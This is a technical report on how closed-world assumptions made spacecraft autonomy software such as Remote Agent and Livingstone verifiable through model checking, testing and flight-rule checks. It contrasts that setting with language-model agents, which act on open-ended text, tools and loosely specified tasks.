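# Closed-world assumptions in the verification of spacecraft autonomy and language-model agents

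## What verification means and what it assumes about the world

Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. It matters most where nobody can step in once the system is running, so space agencies have long experience with it. Engineers who let spacecraft choose their own actions could draw on a complete list of the commands the craft can execute, a physical model of its surroundings, written requirements, and a finite space of plans.

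Language-model agents, programs in which a language model pursues a task by choosing actions and reading their results, now also work without live supervision. They take in open-ended text, their behaviour comes from training, and people often give them tasks that nobody has fully specified. Researchers disagree about whether those four conditions made spacecraft autonomy verifiable, and about whether agents that lack them can get comparable up-front assurance, meaning justified confidence in a system's behaviour before anyone uses it.

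Engineers pair verification with validation, which checks whether the stated requirements are the right ones. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, part of the agency's systems engineering handbook, defines verification as proof that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its approved requirements, and validation as showing that the product does its intended job in its intended environment. Both can use the same tests and inspections, but they differ in what engineers compare the product with. Pecheur, in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, describes verification as doing things right and validation as doing the right things. Pecheur counts any check that a machine can carry out as verification, which leaves validation to human review. Suppose a rover never exceeds the 30-degree tilt limit in its requirements but slides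 on sand at 25 degrees. The rover passes verification even though the requirement is wrong.

The environment has a part in this too, and Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, worked it out with the turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo wants entries never to exceed payments. That is a requirement, and it concerns the world outside the computer. The computer cannot detect an entry. It receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or begins to push the barrier, and it can send signals that lock or unlock the barrier. A specification has to describe the computer's behaviour in those terms alone. To get from the requirement to the specification, Jackson and Zave use facts about the turnstile that hold whatever the software does. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries never outnumber pushes. A locked barrier does not move. If the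 software then locks and unlocks the barrier so that pushes never outnumber coins, it follows that

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

and the zoo has what it asked for.

Every verification result has the form *if the environment behaves as assumed, the system meets its requirement*. If the lock wears out and gives way, visitors can walk in without paying, even though the software still meets its specification and the proof contains no error. The "if" statement remains true when its condition is false, but it no longer guarantees that the requirement is met. A visitor who climbs over the barrier exposes a different problem, a failure of validation. Jackson and Zave define an entry as pushing the barrier fully home, so climbing over does not count as one, and the written requirement still holds with a non-paying visitor inside the zoo.

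### Testing, model checking and theorem proving

A toy system can show the main methods of verification. A box contains a heater and a thermometer. Its temperature is cold, mild or hot, and the heater is on or off, so the system has six states. At each step, the temperature stays the same or rises one level if the heater is on, and stays the same or falls one level if it is off. A controller then reads the thermometer and switches the heater on if the reading is cold, and off otherwise. The box starts cold with the heater off, and the requirement is that it never gets hot.

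| State | What can come next | Reachable from the start? |
|---|---|---|
| cold, off (start) | cold, on | yes |
| cold, on | cold, on; or mild, off | yes |
| mild, off | mild, off; or cold, on | yes |
| mild, on | mild, off; or hot, off | no |
| hot, off | hot, off; or mild, off | no |
| hot, on | hot, off | no |

*Testing* means running the system on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. Each run follows one path through the table. Each step after the first has two possibilities, so a run of 21 steps can unfold in 2²⁰ ways, a little over a million, and a tester will see only a handful of them. Pecheur explains why autonomy makes this worse. In a conventional spacecraft, human operators start each sequence of actions, and a tester can start the same sequences one at a time. An autonomous controller has to contain a response to every combination of events that might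 occur, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the system. Where several parts of the software run at once, a system that passes a test may fail when the test is repeated, because the same inputs can produce a different order of execution.

*Model checking* is an automatic search of a model's reachable states for a violation of a stated property. The checker starts from the initial state, applies the rules of movement repeatedly, and records the states it has visited. For the box, it finds three states, none of them hot, and stops. The million possible runs all pass through the same three states, so the search covers every run. When a checker finds a violation, it reports the steps that lead there, which helps engineers repair the fault. The method's weakness is that the number of states grows quickly. Each additional two-valued component doubles the total, and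 twenty of them would turn the six states of the box into more than six million, about the size that the tools Pecheur described could handle. Engineers therefore usually check a simplified model instead of the full program. Pecheur reports that building this model took more time and skill than checking it. Using a simplified model also assumes that it leaves out nothing relevant to the property.

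*Theorem proving* replaces the search with a logical argument that a computer helps to build and then checks. For the box, the argument uses induction to show that a property holds at the start and that no step can break it. The property "the box is not hot" is too weak, because the state "mild, on" satisfies it but can lead directly to "hot, off". The prover's user has to find a stronger property that holds at the start and still holds after every step, here "the box is not hot, and if it is mild the heater is off". The same argument works for a thermometer with any number of levels, whereas a model checker needs a fixed, finite size. Finding the stronger property is the hard part, and Pecheur judged theorem provers suitable mainly for experts working on small designs.

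If the thermometer jams at "cold", the heater stays on even after the box warms to mild, and a step later the box can be hot. Sunlight could also warm the box while the heater is off. The controller is unchanged in both cases, and the search and the proof were correct, but they relied on the assumptions that the thermometer works and that only the heater can warm the box. An engineer can add the jammed thermometer to the model, which then has twelve states, and the checker will find the fault at once, but someone has to think of that fault first.

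Real verification work involves the same choice, and a stronger assumption reduces the computation a check needs. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis describes a cruise control whose decision-making part is told whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. Without assumptions about these four yes-or-no facts, the model checker had to allow for all 16 combinations at every step. It needed 4,906 states and 32 minutes to prove one property. Dennis then assumed that drivers accelerate only when it is safe and never press both pedals at once, which reduced the proof to 1,677 states and a little over 8 minutes.

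Assumptions about the driver can hide a fault, as the researchers showed when they removed the safeguard that overrode a driver who accelerated unsafely. The altered program still passed the check that relied on those assumptions, though it failed the check that made none about the driver. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at will, only a separate monitor, which compared events with the assumptions as the program ran, raised a warning. Even the more cautious check assumed that the decision-maker only ever receives those four facts.

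### Two meanings of "closed world"

The phrase "closed-world assumption" comes from logic, where it has a narrower meaning. Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) uses it for a rule about answering questions from a database, under which a statement counts as false if the database gives no proof that it is true. For example, an airline's database lists the flights that exist, so if it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a clerk concludes that the flight does not go there. Another of Reiter's examples has four teachers, *a* to *d*, and a table in which *a* and *b* teach student B. Ordinary logic cannot identify anyone who does not teach B, because the table only lists who does. Under the closed-world assumption, *c* and *d* do not teach B.

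Reiter made clear that the closed-world rule presumes total knowledge of the subject, so anyone unsure whether *a* teaches some other student is not justified in using it. The rule can also produce contradictions. Suppose a database contains only the statement that *a* or *b* has some property. Neither can be proved to have the property, so the rule concludes that both lack it, which contradicts the statement.

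In engineering, and in the rest of this report, the closed-world assumption is the premise that nothing outside the model used for verification will matter in operation. Like Reiter's rule, it treats whatever is missing from the record as absent from the world. But Reiter's rule only answers questions that the database can already express. His table has a place for "*c* teaches B", and the rule enters "false" there, whereas the model of the heated box has no place for sunlight. The engineering assumption therefore covers things that nobody has named as well as named things presumed absent. It is a judgment about the physical world that no rule of logic can supply, and researchers on open-world verification hope to rely on it less.

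### Why distant spacecraft act alone

Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), published by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover. A radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to cover that distance. The delay varies with the positions of the two planets, and NASA's *Speaking Percy's Language* gives a range of 3 to 22 minutes for commands to Perseverance. An operator who sees the rover heading for a ledge may be seeing where it was as much as 22 minutes ago, and an order to stop may take another 22 minutes to arrive. Nobody can steer the rover in real time with that delay, so its drivers plan a route on Earth as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send it to the rover to carry out.

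At conjunction, about every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and can cut off contact by disturbing radio signals that pass near it. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated how long these interruptions last for the conjunctions from 2034 to 2049. The average is about 12 days if contact fails whenever Mars appears within 2 degrees of the Sun, and nearly 20 days for equipment that needs 3 degrees of clearance.

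While signals are in transit or contact is lost, a spacecraft has only what its builders gave it. The simplest approach is to give it a stored sequence of commands and a safe state to fall back on. A more ambitious approach is to give it software that plans its actions on board, as Remote Agent did on NASA's Deep Space One probe in 1999. In either case, engineers must have evidence before the signal leaves Earth that the craft will behave as intended.

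### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes how likely each possible word fragment is to come next. An ordinary program builds sentences by repeatedly running the network, picking a fragment and adding it to the text. Because the pick usually involves chance, the same text can lead to different continuations.

An agent runs this process in a loop. The surrounding program gives the model a text containing standing instructions, the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, such as a web search, a mail client or a command line. The model then produces more text. If that text includes a tool request in an agreed format, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer instead of a tool call, or when the program reaches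 a limit on steps, time or cost. The agent learns about its surroundings through the tool results, which may include web pages or emails written by strangers.

A request can be open, just as the agent's surroundings can. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) give the example "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." Searching for flights is easy, but the agent also has to establish which trip and which meeting are meant, whether the travel policy it has found is current, and whether it may buy a ticket or only hold a fare. Armesto and Kolb call a task closed to the extent that the conditions for a valid action are settled beforehand, and open to the extent that the agent has to settle them during the task. They state explicitly that this sense differs from the one in logic. It also differs from the engineering sense, since a task can be open in this way even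 when the agent's surroundings contain nothing unexpected.

### The four conditions

This report compares spacecraft and agents by whether engineers have four things before operation begins. The *command set* is the complete list of instructions a craft can execute. NASA's *Mars Pathfinder Rover Command Dictionary* (1996) is one such list, and it describes the effect of each command. For example, ABORT SEQUENCE discards the rest of the stored sequence, turns off all the motors and other actuators, and generates a status report; it works only as the first command of a new sequence. The *environment model* is the description of the surroundings against which engineers verify the system. The *requirements* for a spacecraft include flight rules, which are written constraints that its commands must never violate. The *plan space* is the set of all sequences of actions that a planner or agent could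 produce.

| Condition | Spacecraft | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Command set | A fixed dictionary in which each command has a documented effect | A list of tools, which may be short, but many tools accept free text such as a program or a message |
| Environment model | Physical models of motion, power, heat and terrain, with known gaps | Usually none for the web pages, files and people the agent will meet |
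| Requirements | Written "shall" statements and flight rules, fixed before operation | A request in everyday language, often incomplete, on top of general instructions and trained behaviour |
| Plan space | Sequences of known activities, within limits of time, power and memory | Sequences of tool calls with free-text contents, within limits on length and cost |

The entries describe typical cases. An agent with two tools and a fixed menu of inputs would be much closer to the spacecraft column, and a rover on unfamiliar ground has a less complete environment model than a probe in empty space. An agent's plan space is strictly finite, because its texts have a maximum length, but a single message of 100 fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms, too many for any checker to list.

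## The case that closed assumptions made spacecraft autonomy verifiable

Around 2000, NASA engineers checked parts of the software for autonomous spacecraft against every combination of events that their models allowed. One explanation is that all four conditions were in place before flight. On this view, each condition was needed to write down a particular check.

Most of the evidence comes from Remote Agent, which controlled Deep Space One for a few days in May 1999. Its planner turned mission goals into a schedule of activities. Its executive carried out the schedule by sending commands, and it deadlocked in flight. A third part, Livingstone, tracked the health of the hardware, diagnosed faults and suggested ways to recover. The planner and Livingstone shared a design that Pecheur calls model-based, in which a general reasoning engine works out what to do from a description of one spacecraft.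 For a new spacecraft, engineers keep the engine and write a new description.

### Turning hardware into finite-state machines

Livingstone's description is an environment model that covers the craft component by component. Monitoring software first converts each physical measurement into one of a few values fixed in advance. A flow meter may register any rate, but Livingstone receives only off, low, nominal or high. Even an event that no engineer foresaw, such as a slow leak, reaches the engine as one of those four values, so Livingstone may misdiagnose the leak but cannot receive an input outside its description.

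In *From Livingstone to SMV*, Pecheur and Simmons illustrate such a description with a valve. The valve has two normal modes, open and closed, and two fault modes, stuck open and stuck closed. At each step it receives an "open" command, a "close" command or no command. For each mode, the description gives facts, such as that a closed valve has no flow, and rules for changing mode. A component can also enter any of its fault modes at any step without a command.

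This makes the valve a finite-state machine, a system with a fixed list of states and fixed rules for moving between them, like the heated box in the previous section. Four modes, three commands and four flow values give 48 combinations, and the facts about each mode rule out some of them. A spacecraft is a large collection of such machines that all change state at the same time. In flight, Livingstone tracks the commands, predicts what the sensors should show and compares that with the readings. If the executive has ordered the valve to open and the flow is still off, Livingstone searches for the most likely set of modes that would explain the reading. The valve may have stuck closed, or something upstream may have failed.

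Pecheur and Simmons wrote a translator, about 4,000 lines long, that converts these descriptions into the input language of SMV, a model checker from Carnegie Mellon University. The two languages describe machines in much the same way, so the conversion is fairly direct. The valve's opening rule becomes

(mode = closed & cmd = open) → (next(mode) = open | next(mode) in faults)

where "&" means "and" and "|" means "or". A closed valve that receives the command to open will be either open or broken at the next step.

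The translator also converts the properties engineers want to check, and it was meant to turn SMV's reports of violations back into Livingstone's terms so that spacecraft engineers would not need to learn SMV. It removed most of the manual modelling that had made model checking slow. It also let engineers check the description Livingstone would use in flight instead of a simplified copy, though that description might still not match the hardware.

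Engineers state properties in temporal logic, a notation for claims about what happens over time. Pecheur gives an example about a heater and a temperature:

AG ((h1.mode = on) → (t1.temp = high))

"A" means "in every possible run" and "G" means "at every step", so the property requires temperature t1 to be high whenever heater h1 is on. It would fail for the heated box, because the box can be cold when the heater comes on.

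Other properties concern what remains possible. Pecheur and Simmons write one for a valve in a fuel plant:

AG (!broken → EF (flow = high))

Here "!" means "not", "E" means "in at least one run" and "F" means "at some point". As long as nothing has broken, there is always some way to get a high flow through the valve. The translator can also account for how likely each fault is. It gives a fault with probability 0.01 the number 2 and a fault with probability 0.001 the number 3, so adding the numbers corresponds to multiplying the probabilities. An engineer can then check whether the system can recover from every combination of faults whose total is below 3. The arithmetic is approximate, but so are the probabilities it uses.

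One check can be written without knowledge of the particular spacecraft. Each rule for leaving a mode has a guard, which is the condition that triggers it, and Livingstone's descriptions work only if exactly one guard holds for the current mode at each step. Suppose an engineer writes that a closed valve opens on the command "open", and elsewhere that it stays closed while the tank is empty. If the command arrives when the tank is empty, both guards hold and the valve has to be open and closed at once. In the translated version, where each rule also allows a fault, the only way to satisfy both rules is for the valve to break. If no guard holds, the description doesn't determine the valve's next mode. For every mode, the translator automatically writes checks that no two guards ever hold together and that at least one always holds.

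These mistakes are easy to make because engineers write the description as separate statements, but its behaviour depends on all of them together. Deep Space One's description ran to several thousand lines. Pecheur and Simmons checked it after conventional testing had finished and still found several bugs, which they call minor. This supports the claim that exhaustive checking finds faults that tests miss, but it does not show that those faults would have endangered the mission.

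### The Mars propellant plant

The largest of these checks was of a plant that would make rocket fuel from the Martian atmosphere. The plant would have to run for months with little human help, so engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center were writing a Livingstone description of it. They used the translator themselves to check that the plant could reach its normal operating conditions and recover from failures.

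An early version of the description had about 10¹⁷ states. The version that Pecheur and Simmons reported in 2000 had about 10⁵⁰ (some copies have lost the superscript and print 1050), and SMV checked it in less than a minute. *Symbolic Model Checking of Domain Models for Autonomous Spacecrafts* (Pecheur, 2001) reports 7.16 × 10⁵⁵ reachable states for a later version. Listing them at a billion per second would take about 2 × 10³⁹ years.

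The ordinary version of SMV ran out of memory on this larger description. A modified version succeeded by first looking for variables whose values follow from those of others. For example, if a valve is closed, its flow must be off, so the checker does not have to store the flow separately. This removed 209 of the 588 yes-or-no variables. The modified checker took 29 seconds and 64 megabytes of memory to confirm that the plant could reach all 163 component modes. *Verification of Intelligent Control Software*, a later overview by Pecheur, puts the time for a model of this size at a matter of minutes.

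The 29-second check shows that every mode in the description can occur, but not that the plant is safe. A mode that could never occur would usually mean that someone had made a mistake. The check matters to the argument because it covered every state the description allowed, on the computers of 2001.

### Why structure mattered more than size

The propellant plant had far more states than the few million that a checker of the period could list one by one. SMV could still check it because it represents sets of states with logical statements instead of listing each state. A machine with 50 components that have 10 modes each has 10⁵⁰ combined states, but a list of all the modes has only 500 entries. If the components do not affect one another, the statement that each component is in one of its modes covers every state. "Pump 7 has failed" covers 10⁴⁹ states if failure is one of the pump's ten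 modes. Adding another component multiplies the number of states by ten but adds only ten entries to the list.

SMV works with statements of this kind, so engineers call its method symbolic model checking. The search spreads out from the start, as with the heated box, but each round works on a condition that covers many states at once. The amount of computation depends mainly on how complicated the conditions become and how many rounds the search takes.

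SMV stores each condition as a binary decision diagram, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, with identical branches merged. The order can greatly affect the diagram's size. Suppose the condition is that each of 25 switches in one row has the same setting as its partner in a second row. A diagram that goes through the switches pair by pair needs 75 questions, three for each pair. A diagram that goes through the whole first row before starting on the second needs a separate branch for each of the first row's 2²⁵ possible settings, which is more than 33 million. Checkers can often find a good order automatically, but some conditions produce an enormous diagram in any order.

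The propellant plant suited this method in both respects. Its parts, such as tanks, valves and sensors, responded to commands but did not carry out long procedures. Commands and failures could affect any part at any step, so each state had a huge number of possible successors. But the plant could reach every state within three transitions of the start, so the search needed very few rounds. Pecheur and Simmons contrast this with ordinary programs that run several processes at once, each following its own sequence of instructions.

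Newer work separates the effects of structure and size more cleanly. *Model Checking of Spacecraft Operational Designs* (Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) modelled a satellite's operating modes, then enlarged the model by copying the satellite's equipment. The largest version had 254 state machines and 5.9 × 10⁷⁸ states. When the machines constrained one another's modes but exchanged no messages, NuSMV, a successor to SMV, checked this version for deadlocks in 50 seconds. Tools that stored each state separately reached their limit somewhere between 19 and 27 machines.

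The researchers then let the machines communicate. In one variant, two machines had to act at the same moment to pass a message. This ruled out some combinations, so the number of states grew more slowly than before, but the model became harder to check. Storm was the only tool to reach the largest version, and NuSMV hit the 30-minute limit well before it. In another variant, messages waited in a queue until the receiver was ready. Storm ran out of memory beyond 37 machines when the queue had room for one message, and beyond 26 when it had room for three.

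Chrszon and colleagues used only one satellite design, so the exact limits may differ for others. They note that early designs usually have far fewer than 254 machines, which keeps the method practical even with messages. While they were building the model, the checker found real design errors in which two sensible-looking constraints together left the satellite unable to do anything.

These results weaken the common argument that the astronomical number of different messages a language-model agent can send is enough to make exhaustive checking impossible. The valve is easy to check because one line describes how it responds to a command in every situation. An agent sends messages to web pages, programs and people, and usually nobody has a comparably short description of how they will respond.

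### Checking the planner's model and its plans

A planner can also produce a very large number of schedules from a short description of the possible activities and the constraints between them. It searches for a schedule that reaches its goals without breaking any constraint. If the description is complete, a model checker can look for unsafe schedules before the planner produces any.

Pecheur reports an early trial at NASA's Ames Research Center in which researchers translated a robot's small planning model by hand for three model checkers and found several flaws that testing had missed. One checker, SMV, took about 0.05 seconds, while the other two, which listed states one at a time, took about 30 seconds. The researchers left out all the model's timing information because none of the checkers could represent it, although timing is a large part of what a planner decides. Havelund, Groce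 and colleagues later built a conversion tool, described in *Automated testing of planning models*, so that engineers could use model checkers more routinely to look for unsafe plans.

A model checker, however, explores everything the description allows, while a planner produces only plans that lead to a goal. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, point out that a checker can therefore report violations that no sound planner would reach. They propose including the goal in the check. Their criticism concerns wasted effort more than missed danger, because if a checker finds no violation anywhere in the model, no plan drawn from that model can contain one.

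Deep Space One's planner was much harder to verify than the robot. Its model defined only 11 kinds of activity for the craft, including firing the engine, using the camera and turning, but the planner had billions of possible inputs and outputs. In *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (2000), Smith, Feather and Muscettola ideally wanted to prove that the planning model guaranteed all the requirements. They thought this might work for some requirements but was "almost certainly undecidable in general", meaning that no procedure could settle every case, even though the list of activities was finite.

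Closed assumptions let engineers check any individual plan automatically. Feather and Smith's *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles* describes a program that loaded each plan into a database and turned the planner's constraints into database queries. The more than 200 constraints all had the same form: for every activity of one kind, there must be an activity of another kind at a certain time relative to it. For example, each idle period of the ion engine had to begin exactly when a period of thrust ended and end exactly when another began, so that the engine's schedule had no gaps.

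Checking a plan is much easier than making one, because the planner has to search through possible schedules while the checker only looks things up in an existing one. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes. Feather and Smith checked thousands of test cases against hundreds of rules. Their program reported separately when a plan had satisfied a rule only because the relevant activity never occurred. A plan with no idle periods satisfies every rule about idle periods, so it provides no evidence that the planner handles them correctly.

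### Flight rules as database queries

A plan can obey every constraint in the planner's model and still be wrong if the constraints are wrong. Smith and his co-workers saw little point in checking the model against itself, so they wrote a second, smaller set of requirements in formal logic. Spacecraft experts reviewed these requirements in English rather than in logic, and a program checked the plans against the formal versions.

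The second set was also useful because the planner's own language was limited. Engineers sometimes had to break a simple rule into several constraints to express it in that language, and they could make mistakes in doing so. The database language was more flexible, so Smith could write the original rule as one query and check whether the plans obeyed it. This tested whether the separate constraints together correctly expressed the rule the engineers intended.

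Engineers at JPL used the same approach on Remote Agent as a whole. Tests of the software produced long logs of the messages between its parts, and experts had to search these for errors by eye. The engineers loaded about 60 logs into a database and wrote the flight rules, and rules about which messages should follow which, as queries. Each query took around two minutes on the whole set, and every log satisfied every rule.

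Pecheur notes that this method checks test results, not the system itself, so it cannot reveal anything about situations the tests never produced. However, the logs came from the complete Remote Agent, whereas model checkers could handle only parts of it. The method was also much quicker to set up. The queries gave definite answers because the flight rules referred to events that appeared in the logs under known names. A rule to use the engine sensibly could not have been checked this way until someone defined "sensibly".

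### Accepting or rejecting a command sequence

A fixed command set allows a check immediately before the craft acts. *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites* (Mussot, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2020) proposed such a check for satellites that photograph the Earth. Most of these satellites follow a list of hundreds or thousands of timed commands, which engineers test on the ground and upload a few times a day. A satellite that could rewrite its own list could respond to an urgent request or delete a photograph that showed only clouds, but nobody on the ground would have tested the new list.

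The verifier is a small program on the satellite that accepts or rejects each list of commands before any of it runs. It contains a state machine for each piece of equipment and each function, with rules taken from the satellite's written requirements. For example, the modulator, which prepares signals for transmission to Earth, takes a fixed time to switch on, and the satellite may switch it on only while the amplifier is on. The verifier goes through the list in order and tracks the state of every component. If it reaches the command MODULON while the amplifier is off, it rejects the whole list. It would also reject a list that made the satellite start taking photographs while pointing at the Sun, which could damage the camera.

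The model includes two strong assumptions about the equipment: no component changes state without a command, and every change takes a known time. A list of commands can therefore unfold in only one way, so the verifier can follow it without searching. This is much less work than checking every list the satellite could ever produce.

The verifier also does not depend on how the satellite wrote the list. Fitting new commands into an existing schedule is a difficult optimisation problem, and Mussot and colleagues expect the software that does it to be too complicated to prove safe. They therefore treat it as untrusted, and allow for it being a decision-making program that nobody can inspect. This is the most ambitious version of the case for closed assumptions, because it requires a closed command set and a model of the equipment but no assumptions about the planner.

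The model is short enough for people to review. Three pages of requirements became a two-page model, and comparing them took a day. The researchers tested the idea on the specification of a research platform, not on a satellite in orbit, and they still relied on human review for one step in turning the model into a program. The verifier's approval also depends on the hardware behaving as the model describes. If the amplifier fails after the check, the satellite will still switch on the modulator.

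### The reasoning engine

In most of this work, engineers checked the description of the spacecraft and trusted the engine that reasons from it. Pecheur acknowledged that model checking could not cover the two together. A correct description and a sound engine can still produce a bad result. The problems are so hard that engines use shortcuts, so a planner may fail to find a plan that exists. Livingstone may also have too few sensor readings to tell which fault has occurred.

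Pecheur's estimate of the number of states shows why the combination was impractical. A complete model would have to include the executive, with perhaps 10 to 100 states, a simulated propellant plant, with about 10⁵⁵, and Livingstone's memory, which holds a history of what the plant may have been doing. Each step of history multiplies the total by 10⁵⁵, so with two steps it passes 10¹⁶⁵. An engineer would also have to model Livingstone's internal data, which Pecheur expected to be laborious and error-prone.

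The reply is that the engine needs to be proved correct only once, because it is a general program built around a few published algorithms and stays much the same from one spacecraft to the next. Its designers can do this with a theorem prover, and later projects can rely on the proof, as C programmers rely on the compiler that turns their code into machine instructions. Most new mistakes will then be in the new description, which is the part that model checking can handle.

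This is a reasonable way to divide the work, and Livingstone did serve several projects. But Pecheur and Simmons left the proof to the engine's designers, so their results assume that the engine is correct. Even a complete proof would show only that the program follows its algorithm, not that the algorithm finds a good answer in time.

Later work dealt with part of this gap by checking whether the sensors provide enough information for even a perfect engine to identify a fault. Pecheur and his colleagues made two copies of the spacecraft model and had a checker search for a pair of runs with identical commands and readings, where the fault had occurred in only one. If such a pair exists, no engine could distinguish the two runs. For example, a closed valve and a valve stuck closed look the same until someone tries to open the valve. The checker could analyse large Livingstone models this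 way in seconds.

Another tool, Livingstone PathFinder, ran the real engine against a simulated spacecraft. An engineer wrote a script of possible commands and faults, and the tool worked through the alternatives, returning to earlier points to try different branches. Pecheur's group used it on a 535-component model of the X-34 space vehicle's propulsion system. The tool tested the engine and the description together and needed no separate model of the engine. Because it covered only the situations in the script, it was a more systematic kind of testing and not a proof.

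The compiler comparison also depends on separating the engine from the description. Pecheur wrote that any verification in advance "becomes problematic" for systems that adapt while they operate, and named neural networks as one of the techniques involved. He suggested that such a system might check each change to itself before adopting it. A trained network raises a related difficulty even if it never changes again, because it has no separate list of components and rules for a translator to pass to a model checker.

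## The case that testing, layered protection and ground teams did most of the work

Most of the checks in the previous section covered one part of a larger system, and several were research projects that ran alongside a mission. Managers relied mainly on other evidence when deciding whether to let autonomous software control a spacecraft. In *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, Chien (2022) reviewed the major autonomy software that had flown in space and found that testing and human review took up most of the effort in every case. On this view, engineers came to trust the software because of tests, overlapping safeguards and people on the ground who could step in, and formal proof played a small part.

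Chien, who co-heads the artificial intelligence group at JPL, divides verification methods other than testing into informal and formal ones. Informal methods, such as design reviews, safety analyses and coding rules, depend on people's knowledge. Formal methods use analysis or search to prove that software has or lacks a particular property. Model checking is formal, but Chien counts the work as partly informal if an expert first has to translate the program by hand.

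In most of these systems the only formal method was a static analyser, which scans a program's code, without running it, for likely mistakes such as using memory the program has already released. The analyser has no information about the mission, so a planner can pass every check and still schedule a drive that drains the battery.

| Software | What it did | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent on Deep Space One, 1999 | Planned activities, ran them and diagnosed faults | Model checking of part of the executive; automatic checks of plans |
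| Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One, 2004–2017 | Planned new observations after analysing its own images | Static analysers; some automatically generated checks |
| AEGIS on three Mars missions | Picked targets for the rovers' instruments | Static analysers |
| Curiosity's flight software | Ran the whole rover | Model checking of critical code; automatically generated code; static analysers |
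| IPEX, a small satellite | Processed instrument data on board | Static analysers |
| Perseverance's onboard planner, from 2023 | Schedules the rover's day | Static analysers |

### Five errors in Remote Agent's executive

Remote Agent had more formal verification than any other autonomous system in the table, and it still failed in flight. The failure was in the executive, which ran many tasks at once. A task often needs a condition to hold while it runs, such as the camera being on. To keep tasks from working against each other, the executive required each one to lock the conditions it needed in a shared lock table. A small program, the daemon, slept until either the lock table or a database of the spacecraft's actual state changed, then woke and compared the two. If a locked condition no longer held, the daemon interrupted the tasks that depended on it.

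*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues checked this part of the executive in April and May 1997. They used SPIN, a model checker for programs in which several processes run at once. They reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model with a limited number of tasks, and checked two requirements. A task had to release all its locks before it ended, and if a locked condition failed, every task that relied on it had to stop eventually.

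SPIN led them to five errors. One made the program do some work twice, which was harmless. The other four arose when processes ran in an unexpected order, and one of those was in the daemon:

1. The daemon checks the table and finds nothing wrong.
2. It looks at a counter of recent changes, sees no new ones and decides to sleep.
3. Before it falls asleep, a condition fails on the spacecraft and the database sends a signal.
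4. The daemon goes to sleep without having noticed the signal, and the tasks that depend on the failed condition carry on.

The researchers proposed making the check and the decision to sleep a critical section, a stretch of code that other processes cannot interrupt.

Each search took 20 seconds or less and covered at most about 200,000 states. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and the checking took about a week of work. The five errors it revealed were all real, but the researchers chose what to leave out of the model by judgment and did not prove that the omissions were safe, so the model could have missed other errors in the real program.

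### Testing Remote Agent

The model checking was a feasibility study. Remote Agent's developers relied on conventional tests to qualify it for flight, as Nayak, Bernard and colleagues describe in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*. Their most realistic test equipment included spare flight hardware and could not run faster than real time. On one such testbed, they completed only ten tests in four weeks. They therefore ran most tests on cheaper computers with their own simulators, some of which ran seven times faster than real time.

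They tried about 200 variations of the planner's starting conditions and goals on these simulators, along with hundreds of the most likely hardware faults. They ran six of the most likely and most serious abnormal situations on a more realistic testbed, and used the flight-like equipment mainly to test the planned mission.

Nayak and colleagues report that this testing uncovered more than 800 faults in six months, while Havelund and colleagues put the total at 100 to 200 in 18 months. The developers also fixed many faults without filing a report. On either count, testing found far more faults than SPIN did. But SPIN examined only one small part of the system, and the executive's programmers thought that testing would probably have missed the faults SPIN found there.

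As the flight approached, the team no longer fixed every bug it found. Any change to the code would invalidate some earlier test results, and there was little time to repeat the tests. A board of senior team members voted on each proposed change and rejected 18 of 66, including 6 of the last 10. The team often left a bug in place and restricted the planned mission to avoid triggering it.

Some late problems came from wrong assumptions in the tests. The planner's tests assumed the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took more than an hour. In early 1999 the mission's managers also cut the experiment from six days to two, which removed the slack between activities and made planning harder. The planner could now run out of time before finding a plan.

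Because the team could not test every possible plan, they worked out 25 moments at which a new plan would have a different structure, and ran 88 tests at, near or between those moments. The tests exposed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible starting times, so the team prepared a procedure for continuing the experiment if that happened.

Remote Agent was an experiment, so it did not have to meet the testing standards for flight software. Instead, the ground or the spacecraft's own fault protection could disable it completely with a single command. A manager program in the ordinary flight software handled all communication between Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft. On shutdown, the manager cut off that communication first and then stopped Remote Agent. Nayak and colleagues report that this control was important in persuading the Deep Space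 One project that operators could easily take the spacecraft back.

### The deadlock of May 1999

On 6 May 1999, before the Remote Agent experiment began, an anomaly put Deep Space One into safe mode, which protects a spacecraft by stopping its normal work and running only essential equipment until instructions arrive. Full recovery took the team about a week. That left only one week for Remote Agent, so the project skipped a 12-hour trial meant to build confidence and went straight to the two-day experiment.

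Remote Agent took control on Monday 17 May. Around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, operators saw that it had not turned off the ion engine as planned. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, but the spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger. The operators used the executive's low-level commands to collect information about the fault and then ended the experiment. By late afternoon the developers had found the cause.

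Two processes in the executive had deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The first had checked for new signals and found none, but one arrived before it began to wait. Two years earlier, SPIN had found the same mistake in a different part of the executive, the daemon. The deadlock had not appeared in more than 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight system testbed because it depended on two events happening in a particular order.

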